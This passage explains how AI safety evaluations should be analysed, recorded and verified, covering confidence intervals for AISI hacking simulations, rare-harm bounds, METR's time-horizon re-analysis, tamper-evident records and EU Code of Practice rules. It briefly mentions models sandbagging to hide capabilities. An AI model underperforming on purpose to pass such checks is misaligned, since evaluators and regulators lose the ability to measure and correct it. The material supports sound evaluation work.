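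The GLMMs also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the models, and that difficulty for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. Two sets of tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one on reading tables and one on judging logical arguments, had average scores of about 83%. But the table questions differed more from each other, and the models' results on a given table question were more consistent from one attempt to the next. Auditors can use these estimates to choose which questions to check, because a question that is far harder than the others in its set may be broken.

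The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The task difficulties have to roughly follow the assumed curve. In the simplest version, a task that is harder for one AI model also has to be harder for the others by the same amount. The six unsolvable tasks in the invented example would break the first assumption because no amount of ability would help with them. The analyst would have to remove them before fitting the GLMM. NIST says that GLMMs offer some ways to check their assumptions, which a plain average doesn't.

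*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how much the choice of statistical method can matter. In one of its comparisons of AI and human reviews of scientific papers, it measured how often GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human reviewer were factually correct. A test on averages for each reviewed paper gave a borderline p-value of 0.046, while a GLMM on the same data gave one below 0.001. The paper attributes this to the GLMM's greater statistical power. That may be right, but the GLMM also assumed that the difference between two reviewers was the same on every reviewed paper, apart from chance. If the difference varied, the GLMM's p-value is too low. When only the model with more assumptions gives a clear result, a careful analyst reports both results.

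### Ten runs of one attack

Some tests are too expensive to run hundreds of times. The UK's AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

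The usual formula for confidence intervals relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies it for large samples, but it is unreliable for samples this small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated data with a known success rate. Even with 100 independent questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets everything right or everything wrong, the interval shrinks to a single point, so ten failures in ten attempts would wrongly rule out any chance of success. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did badly.

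An exact interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this by including only true rates that are compatible with the result. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end is the rate at which 3 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would. The interval is about 7% to 65%. For 6 in 10, it is about 26% to 88%. Exact intervals tend to be a little too wide, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is about 11% to 60% for 3 in 10. For a safety decision, an interval that is slightly too wide is a smaller mistake than one that is too narrow. Standard software calculates all three.

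The two intervals for Mythos Preview overlap heavily. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). These 20 runs are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. AISI had other evidence. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

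One genuine success would have been enough to show that Mythos Preview can complete the attack. The claim that it does so about 30% of the time needs to be reported with the interval. Neither result shows how it would do on a different network, because all ten runs repeated one task in the same simulation.

Counting completed steps uses more of the information from each run. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's graph shades the range between each model's worst and best run, which readers could mistake for a confidence interval. More runs usually narrow a confidence interval, but they either widen this range or leave it unchanged.

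Bowyer and colleagues count anything below a few hundred tasks as small, so their advice also applies to the 120 tasks in the invented example. The danger is limited in this example because the formula fails most badly for scores near 0% or 100%. The analyst could check the interval with Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for grouped data, which gives each task its own success rate.

### When nothing happens

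A model that does nothing harmful in 400 independent runs could still have a true rate of harmful behavior above zero. If that rate were 0.75%, the model would have a 5% chance of showing no harmful behavior in 400 runs, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 0.75%. With no harmful runs, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be 0.92%, so the report should state which bound it gives.

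"We observed no harmful behaviour in 400 runs" is accurate, but the upper bound of 0.75% on the rate of harmful behaviour is more informative. At that rate, a model that handles a million conversations could misbehave in 7,500 of them. Kaur calculates that a model that causes harm once in 1,000 prompts would still get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

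The amount of evidence a regulator needs depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. That regulator needs a result that shifts the odds a hundredfold. If the test must distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, this takes 915 trials without harm, about twice as many as a tenfold shift would take.

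If the 400 runs were instead five attempts at each of 80 scenarios, and all five always ended the same way, the team would have only 80 independent results and the upper bound would rise to 3.7%. With no incidents, the team can't tell from the data how strongly the attempts are related, so it has to estimate that from earlier tests or also report the cautious 3.7% bound.

Whether an evaluation counts prompts or responses determines which harm rate can be calculated. According to Kaur, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives an exact confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produced a harmful response. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. The share of responses that were harmful would be more useful, because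 users receive responses, but it can't be calculated from the card.

A red-team expert who tries 100 prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the last answer, has carried out one trial rather than 100. That one trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose such a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. A fixed list of prompts used to distinguish a 0.1% harm rate from a 0.05% rate would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a harmful answer, to provide the same evidence. But if the same experts would succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

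To measure the first rate, evaluators have to try their method on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that developers often have such models but almost never publish the result. The second rate is harder to measure because somebody has to decide which models count as acceptable. Readers should therefore be wary of the claim "our experts could not break it" when the report doesn't include how often the same experts succeed elsewhere.

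### Comparing two models

Developers often argue that a new model is no more dangerous than one already on sale. The best comparison gives both models the same tasks and subtracts one score from the other on each task. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. If the standard error of each model's score is SE₁ or SE₂ and the correlation between their task averages is r, then:

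standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Suppose an older model scored 49% on the 120 hacking tasks, against 57% for the new one, with the same spread and a correlation of 0.6 between the two models' task scores (invented figures). A paired comparison gives a difference of 8 points with an interval of 1.6 to 14.4, which is evidence of a real increase. Ignoring the correlation widens the interval to −2.1 to 18.1, which includes zero and so isn't evidence of an increase. Pairing requires no extra runs, but the analyst needs the older model's result on each task, not just a published average.

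The interval of −2.1 to 18.1 includes zero, but it also includes an increase of 18 points, so it doesn't show that the two models are equally capable. To claim that the new model is no more capable, the developer should choose beforehand the largest increase that wouldn't matter, say 5 points, and show that the whole interval lies below it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes such limits in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference it detects must be a false alarm.

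### Whether the test could have found anything

Power is the chance that a test will detect a true difference of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. The paired comparison above reaches 80% power when the true difference is about 9 points, or 2.8 standard errors. To distinguish a 30% completion rate on the simulated network from a 60% one with the same power, AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint, with up to 100 million tokens in each run.

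Detecting changes in rare harms takes far more prompts. Kaur calculates that AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and that an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. A developer that ran AdvBench on two versions of a model and found no significant difference would therefore have learned very little. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does this kind of calculation, so teams have little excuse for not checking before a test whether it is large enough.

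### Testing many things at once

If an evaluator tests 20 behaviours and none has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" change at the 5% level, assuming the tests are independent. Two common methods correct for this. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. The evaluator compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings.

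Take five invented p-values: 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.300. Without correction, four are significant. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three and Holm keeps two.

The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every test the team ran, not just those that look interesting, so *evalci* applies it to all pairwise comparisons between models. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of chatbots with and without web search, corrected its main tests together. It labelled its secondary tests exploratory and reported their uncorrected p-values.

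Correcting for multiple tests prevents false alarms but also means that evaluators miss some real dangers. If a test for sabotage gives a p-value of 0.02 that is not significant after Holm's correction, the team shouldn't report sabotage as established, but it should repeat the test with more scenarios. However, a developer claiming that ten risks are all below their limits needs no correction if it shows this separately for each risk, because a model that exceeds any limit would still have to pass the test for that risk.

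### Allowing for mistakes by the grader

Once people have regraded a random sample of an automated grader's verdicts, the analyst can use the error rates they found to correct the score:

true rate = (reported rate − false-pass rate) ÷ (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

Suppose a grader marks 57% of answers as successes, passing 95% of good answers and wrongly passing 10% of bad ones (invented figures). The corrected success rate is 55.3%. The interval should also get wider, because both error rates are estimates from a sample of regraded answers. If people regraded 100 good and 100 bad answers, a margin of 7.2 points would become about 9.4.

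When a behaviour is rare, the grader's errors can affect the reported rate more than the model's behaviour does. If the grader mistakenly flags 1% of harmless transcripts and catches 90% of harmful ones, a reported rate of 1.2% corresponds to a true rate of about 0.2%. If it actually flags 1.2% of harmless transcripts, the same reported rate corresponds to a true rate of zero, so people have to read every flagged transcript.

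Grading errors also distort some measures more than others. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), wrong answer keys in a customer-service benchmark made agents look overconfident when they had solved the task. When the Princeton researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, the agents' scores for predicting their own success improved in almost every case.

### METR's re-analysis

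METR's time horizons show what happens when somebody redoes the statistics of a widely quoted result. METR attempts each of about 230 tasks several times, usually eight, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon at 50% reliability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's code also penalized steep curves, which METR (2026) explained in March 2026 had been a mistake. The penalty flattened the curves, and for strong models a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

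METR then tested other reasonable analysis choices. These choices changed the estimate most for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| A different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, within 5–10% for most others |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
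| Allowance for errors in the task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but possibly 0% or 60% |

The shape of the curve matters because models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. Under the standard curve, such a failure is nearly impossible for a strong model, so fitting one flattens the curve. METR demonstrated this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Opus 4.6's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

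METR's preferred explanation for the drop on private tasks is that a few tasks can move the whole estimate. This fits the evidence, as nearly all of the drop came from five public tasks on improving AI research code, a kind of work at which Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good. Training on the public tasks could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

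Errors in the task lengths are harder to correct. METR often has only an estimate of how long a person would take, and about 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The lengths of the longest tasks in the suite are therefore likely to be overestimates. To correct for this, METR added more error to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extended the trend backwards to estimate what they would be without any error. On the private tasks alone, this method gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure.

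METR notes that most of these alternatives give results inside its published intervals, which often extend from half the estimate to double it, and it still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But nearly all the reasonable alternatives it tried lowered the recent 50% horizons, so the central estimates are probably too high. The intervals don't show this, because they describe random error in both directions. Someone quoting the 12-hour estimate should give its interval and add that the estimate is probably too high.

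Adding more long tasks would do the most to narrow the uncertainty. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, and the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or longer had a measured human completion time.

AISI has the same difficulty with its hacking tasks. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the data can't show how long a task must be before it begins to fail. The trend over time is better supported. Before Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

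## Keeping records from which the result can be checked or repeated

METR could try other curves and other sets of tasks because it had kept the results of its attempts. If an evaluator keeps only a score, a regulator cannot check it. The evaluator also needs to keep a provenance record, which ties a result to the exact model, task version, code, settings and transcripts behind it.

A score can be meaningless without a record of the settings used to produce it. In the self-published book *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave one model the same school mathematics problems under different length limits. The model scored 0.08% when limited to 8 tokens per answer and 93.18% when limited to 1,024. Verma also scored a single set of the model's responses using three different rules for picking out the final answer, and the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

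### What to keep for each run

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and actions in the test environment, along with the logs of any other model that grades the answers. It also advises them to record the model version, the provider, the settings and the code commit, which identifies the exact state of the code. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision.

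The guidance also calls for a label on each log showing whether the run was final or was for debugging or tuning. The team should attach this label before the run starts, because otherwise it could later label a disappointing final run as debugging or tuning. Verma recommends an automatic check that rejects any record that has a missing field or names a version that can change, such as "main".

Here is a record for one of the 600 attempts in the invented hacking test.

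| Field | Entry (all invented) | Why the team keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Run label | Final test, task 47, attempt 3 of 5 | Keeps trial runs out of the score |
| Model version | Final checkpoint, reduced-refusal version B, with the developer's hash of the weights | Identifies what the team tested |
| Provider and serving | Developer's test server, software version 4.2, 16-bit weights | Helps explain a different result elsewhere |
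| Safeguards | Refusal training reduced, outside filters off | Separates inability from blocked requests |
| Task and harness | Task set 1.3.0, harness 2.1.0 | Reveals whether a task changed between runs |
| Code | Commit 7e1c9a4, with a saved image of the test computer | Allows another team to rebuild the test |
| Prompts | Full system and task prompts, as sent | Exposes hints and unclear instructions |
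| Sampling and reasoning | Temperature 1.0, high reasoning effort, no seed available | Fixes how the model produced its answers |
| Budget | 50 million tokens allowed, 18.4 million used, stopped on submitting the flag | Shows whether the limit ended the attempt |
| Transcript | Complete file, with its hash and start and end times | Holds the evidence for the outcome |
| Grading | Scoring program: success. Scanner: shortcut, confidence 8, with the scanner's own log | Allows someone to regrade the attempt |
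| Human labels | Two reviewers, working separately: shortcut | Shows who made the final judgement and whether they agreed |
| Exclusion | Not repeated because access had ended. Failure in the main score, success in the second | Lets a reader undo the decision |

Under the guidance, evaluators should also record which settings they tried during tuning, which they discarded, and why. Without those notes, nobody can tell whether the final harness was the best of 3 or the best of 300. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting results, sets a much lower minimum. It flags a result as hard to reproduce if the temperature or token limit is missing, and for agents it also requires the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits. Another team could use those fields to attempt the test, but nobody could check the original result from them.

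### Three ways to check a result

| Check | What the checker needs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score from stored transcripts | Transcripts, labels, exclusion rules and analysis code | Wrong arithmetic, wrong grades, exclusions that break the plan | A mislabelled model, weak elicitation, runs left out of the archive |
| Run the same test again | The same model, tasks, harness and settings, and money for computing | A lucky result, an undocumented step, a change in serving | Broken tasks and leaked answers, which affect both runs |
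| Test the same claim with new tasks | The model, a precise definition of the capability, and specialists to write tasks | A score that depended on particular tasks or on leaked answers | A poor definition, if the new tasks share it |

Recomputing results from existing data is the easiest check, and it finds mistakes. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) describes how Ku reprocessed Siddiqui's earlier data on AI models that approved or declined 50 cases. The main counts matched, but the models had given changing reasons for an unchanged decision in 22 of 100 model-case pairs, not 24 as previously stated. The original publication had also described the paired models as predecessors and successors, although they were only members of the same family. Recalculation could not have exposed that error, and correcting it required information from outside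 the data, such as the hosting company's list of recommended replacements.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on people who use AI, cites social science evidence on how often results hold up when other researchers check them. When researchers reanalysed the same data with their own methods, 74% reached the same broad conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original number. About half of published claims held up with new data. Knowing that a result had passed one kind of check was almost no help in predicting whether it would pass another, so a regulator who can recompute a score from the records shouldn't take that as a sign that new tasks would give the same score. Rerunning an AI model on the same tasks checks only its benchmark accuracy, and new tasks are needed to check its generalized accuracy.

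The guidelines for trials rank studies on four levels, and an evaluator of AI models could adapt them:

- Disclosure: the evaluator states whether it registered a plan, kept transcripts and saved its code.
- Sharing: it deposits these materials where others can use them.
- Verification: an independent party confirms that the code runs and produces the reported figures, and that the plan's timestamp is earlier than the data.
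- Repeatability: other teams redo the analysis, try different methods and collect new data.

Each of the first three levels builds on the one before. An evaluator can't share hazardous tasks publicly, but it can make verification possible by giving a regulator the full archive. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

### Why an exact repeat usually fails

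A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which an evaluator can't control.

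Usually the differences are too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token. An agent may then run a different command, which leaves the two runs working from different computer states. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the sampling.

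Changes in the serving software have larger effects. When Verma switched between two programs that carry out the same step of the model's calculation, at temperature zero, the output text changed on 55.1% of 256 mathematics problems, compared with less than 1% when he repeated runs without switching. Accuracy changed much less, from 90.2% to 92.6%. Verma also cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five serving programs, and the success rate of attacks on a model's safeguards varied by 8.9 points. A developer that updates its serving software without notice can therefore change a safety result even if the model stays the same.

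If the original team didn't record how it served the model, a team that repeats the evaluation may never find out what changed. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compares local reruns of three models on fourteen public benchmarks with the official records, item by item. The comparison revealed differences in which questions were used, as well as answers that were empty or cut short, but the team couldn't always determine the cause because serving details were missing.

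Providers eventually take models out of service. Ku and Siddiqui report 22 retirements at three providers, with a median of about 16 months between release and retirement. European law requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years, but not to keep the model running. A replacement model may not reproduce the original's results. When Ku and Siddiqui compared Llama 3.3 70B with the replacement its host recommended, the two models reached different decisions in 19 of 50 cases. They had run with different settings, which may explain part of the difference.

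Tests that use the live web are also hard to repeat, because pages change, disappear or start to include the answer to the task. The International Network recommends cutting off internet access where a test doesn't need it. Where a test does need it, the team can save a copy of every page the agent opens and serve those copies when repeating the test. But if the agent takes a different route the second time, it will request pages that the team didn't save.

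### Repeating a test closely enough

A developer can make a model's outputs exactly repeatable if it accepts slower processing. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving mode that gives the same output whatever the batch size. This mode is about 34% slower on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's earlier version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another method, LLM-42, which slows only the requests that need exact repetition, so an evaluator could use it without slowing the service for the developer's other customers.

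Evaluators need to know whether repeating the test would give a similar score, and few need the model to produce identical text. To check this, they can preserve the main parts of the test and allow for chance in the rest. The developer keeps the tested checkpoint, its safeguards and its serving software, and agrees to restore them on request for a fixed period. The evaluator keeps an image of the test computers, with every program at a fixed version and local copies of any websites the test uses. If the model's weights are public, the evaluator can store those too.

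Both sides then agree how far a second score may differ before they treat it as a discrepancy. In the invented test, the headline score was 57.0%, and chance variation between attempts gave it a margin of 2.6 points. The same variation affects a repeat of all 600 attempts, so the margin for the difference between the two scores is √2 × 2.6, or about 3.7 points.

| Repeat of the invented test | Difference that chance could explain |
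|---|---:|
| Same 120 tasks, five attempts each | ±3.7 points |
| Same 120 tasks, one attempt each | ±6.4 points |
| 120 new tasks from the same source, five attempts each | About ±10 points |

A repeat that scores 50% is therefore a reason to look for a cause only if it used the same tasks. A score inside the range doesn't rule out a change, because even the full repeat would usually miss a real fall of 3 points. The second team also has to audit its transcripts in the same way, or it will compare a corrected score with an uncorrected one.

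### Making changes to the record detectable

A developer may suspect that an evaluator altered a transcript after an argument about the result, and a regulator may suspect either of them. The team can make later changes detectable in four steps:

1. Compute a hash of every file, as a team can for its test plan.
2. Combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and continue until a single code remains. This code, called a Merkle root, changes if anyone alters any of the files.
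3. Sign the Merkle root with a private digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it.
4. Send the root to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time and its own signature, or publish it in a log to which people can add entries but from which they can't remove any.

An inspector who has the Merkle root can check one of 600 transcripts using about ten other hashes, without seeing the other transcripts. A small project can manage the work. *Geist in the Machine* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, stores hashes of the dialogue log and the configuration with each new result, along with the version of the marking scheme and the name of the judge model.

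As with the test plan, a hash starts to protect the records only when someone outside the team receives it. A fabricated transcript also has a valid hash, and a signature identifies the signer but doesn't show that the content is true. A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but the team may have written it weeks earlier.

The hashes also can't reveal a run that the team left out. The team can make omissions detectable by numbering all 600 planned attempts and timestamping the list before testing starts. The archive can also be checked against the developer's logs. If the logs show that the evaluator used 40 billion tokens and the archive accounts for only 25 billion, the evaluator has to explain the other 15 billion.

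A hash can also reveal a file's content if the content is easy to guess. For example, if a file contains only a four-digit code, anyone can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) claims that hashes of private values reveal nothing about their content, which is wrong in such cases. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this kind of guessing, as long as the team keeps the string secret along with the file.

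### Matching the tested model to the released one

An authentic transcript can still come from the wrong model. The evaluator usually sees only the model name that the developer's server returns, and the developer may train the model further after the test, compress it or send some customers' requests to a cheaper model. In the invented plan, the team deliberately tests a version that refuses less than the released one. The developer therefore has to show that both versions come from the same checkpoint and disclose what it changed in each.

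The simplest evidence is a signed statement from the developer containing hashes of the tested and released weights, an account of how it made the reduced-refusal version, and a list of later changes to the weights, system prompt and filters. An evaluator without the weights can't check the hashes, but an inspector could watch the developer compute them on the machines that serve customers. If the weights are public, anyone can compute the hash of the released version.

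The evaluator can also compare the model's behaviour before and after release. While it still has access, it asks the model some harmless questions many times and stores the answers, then later asks the public version the same questions. Researchers developed such tests to catch companies that claim to resell access to one model but secretly supply another. The method in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) needs 250 responses, 50 to each of five questions. Across 16 models, it clearly distinguished honest service from full substitution, even when the substitute was from the same model family. *KBF* (2026), which tests the limits of what a model knows, detected all 60 substitutions in its main trial and raised no false alarms in 30 honest cases, even though the serving settings varied.

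A model switch is harder to detect when only a fraction of requests goes to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. With 200 queries, *API-TAIL* (2026) detected 10% dilution in 33% to 100% of cases, depending on the models and prompts, with a false-alarm rate below 10%.

A match in these tests is weaker evidence when evaluators are checking whether a developer changed its own model. A week of extra training may alter a dangerous skill while hardly affecting answers to harmless questions. A mismatch is also ambiguous, since a new system prompt could cause it. Evaluators should use these comparisons to decide when to ask the developer for an explanation, not to confirm that nothing changed.

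Special hardware can provide much stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor can sign a report containing a hash of the code it loaded and a one-time number from the person checking. The number prevents anyone from presenting an old report as new.

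*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applied this to safety tests. The developer loads its encrypted model into the environment, and the auditor loads its encrypted tasks and code, so neither has to show its material to the other. The hardware then signs a statement linking hashes of the model, tasks and code to the result, and posts it to a public log. After release, the model runs in a similar environment, and each customer receives a signed confirmation that the audited model produced the answer. The system can also certify that one version of a model was made from another by a stated process. The paper used this for compression, and a developer might adapt it to reduced-refusal versions.

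The prototype is far too slow for a large evaluation. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model by current standards, at under 2 tokens a second. Processing 100,000 tokens cost 5.80 dollars, against 0.12 dollars on an ordinary graphics processor. At those prices, the 30 billion tokens in the invented plan would cost 1.74 million dollars instead of 36,000. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics processors to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times the ordinary price, but the largest models need many processors working together, which the secure hardware didn't support in 2025. Users also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The signature covers only what ran, so a badly designed test would also receive one.

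### Keeping the evidence secret without losing it

The records needed to check a result can be dangerous to release. A transcript of a successful attack may contain working attack code. Reasoning traces and system prompts may reveal trade secrets. Published tasks may end up in the training data of later models. A single archive of all this material is also an attractive target for thieves.

Separating the records by risk is better than deleting the transcripts. Deletion would remove the danger but also most of the evidence, because a hash is useless once nobody has the file. In the invented test, a table of 600 outcomes with neutral task numbers contains nothing hazardous, and anyone could use it to recompute the scores and intervals. The evaluator can give the Merkle root to an outsider, then encrypt the transcripts and store them offline.

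If the evaluator holds the only key to the sealed archive, it can refuse an inspection or lose the key. In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds a copy of the key and opens the archive under conditions both sides agreed beforehand, such as a regulator's request, a serious incident or a dispute over the result. The same party could hold the model's weights so that the evaluation can be repeated after the developer retires the model. Developers have good reason to fear theft of the weights, so a government facility or a vault that needs two parties' keys would suit them better than an evaluator's office.

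In a supervised inspection, the inspector reads transcripts on a computer without an internet connection and takes away only notes that a security officer has checked. The inspector can read a random sample instead of every record. If 60 of the 600 records were wrong, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. The inspector has to draw the sample, because an evaluator could pick its tidiest transcripts. Because an outside party already holds the Merkle root, the evaluator can't fix a record undetected after learning that it is in the sample.

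The developer may object that every inspection exposes its secrets to another outsider. A trusted execution environment could reduce this exposure by running the inspector's analysis on the sealed transcripts and releasing only the totals. This is enough to recalculate a score, but a person still has to read the transcript to judge whether an odd sequence of commands was a shortcut. The contract should therefore name acceptable inspectors, or say how the two sides will choose them, before the first run, because once the result is known, a side that dislikes it has a reason to reject every candidate.

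## What regulators can require, and what they cannot yet

An inspector who relies on a contract sees only what the developer agreed to show. A law can compel more, but the laws in force in December 2026 impose different duties. A duty to publish requires a developer to disclose its safety procedures or its results. A duty to be audited requires it to let an outside party check its conduct against a standard. A duty to test before release requires it to examine a model before customers get it, though its own staff may be allowed to do the testing. A developer can meet any one of these duties without meeting the others, and none of the main European and American laws requires an official's approval before release.

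### The European Union's law and its code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. Developers must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

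The Act says little about how to test models, and a developer can comply by testing a model entirely in-house. The detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test. Signing the Code is optional, and a developer that doesn't sign can show in another way that it complies with the Act.

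Appendix 3 of the Code commits signatories to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary suggests how a developer might demonstrate each one.

| Quality | Evidence the Code suggests |
|---|---|
| Internal validity | Large enough samples, calculations of statistical power, repeated runs under varied conditions, detailed reading of transcripts, test data kept out of training, blinded graders |
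| External validity | A description of the test environment, of how it differs from the real world, and of how varied it is |
| Reproducibility | A successful repeat by an independent party, or secure release of the data, code, environment and elicitation methods to the AI Office |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code lists the items in the table as examples, so a developer may choose other evidence. It also sets no numerical requirements. The invented hacking test had 120 tasks and a margin of error of 7.2 points either way. Because the Code does not define "large enough", the AI Office would have to argue with the developer about whether 120 tasks are enough.

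The Code is more concrete about elicitation. Testers must at least match what the relevant malicious users could get out of the model, give it the kind of tools it will have in its expected use, and minimise the risk that it sandbags. A developer that tested a coding agent through a chat interface with no tools would therefore struggle to claim that it had followed the Code.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had far less. Because the figure is an example, a shorter evaluation isn't automatically a breach, but a developer that allows five days would need to explain why. Evaluators must also get adequate access to the model, but this includes its activations, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards only "as appropriate".

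### When the Code requires an outsider

Signatories have to use independent external evaluators in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. One applies when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. The other applies when the developer looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but can't appoint any. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

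To qualify for the exception for similar models, a new model must score at most negligibly higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks. But broken tasks or a faulty grader can hide a real improvement, and a model that sandbags would also score low. The Code reduces this danger by requiring a wide safety margin for measurement error. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk and know of no difference between the models that would increase risk. Still, the developer makes all these judgements before any outsider has seen the model.

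The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions. The definition doesn't settle whether an ordinary fee creates financial dependence. One contract may be trivial to a large consulting firm but provide most of a small nonprofit's income.

The Code also forbids the developer from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside test without the evaluator's express permission. This gives private test questions some of the protection that an evaluator would otherwise have to negotiate.

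### What access the Commission can demand

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model itself, rather than rely on evaluators chosen by the developer, if the information it has requested from the developer isn't enough to judge compliance. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

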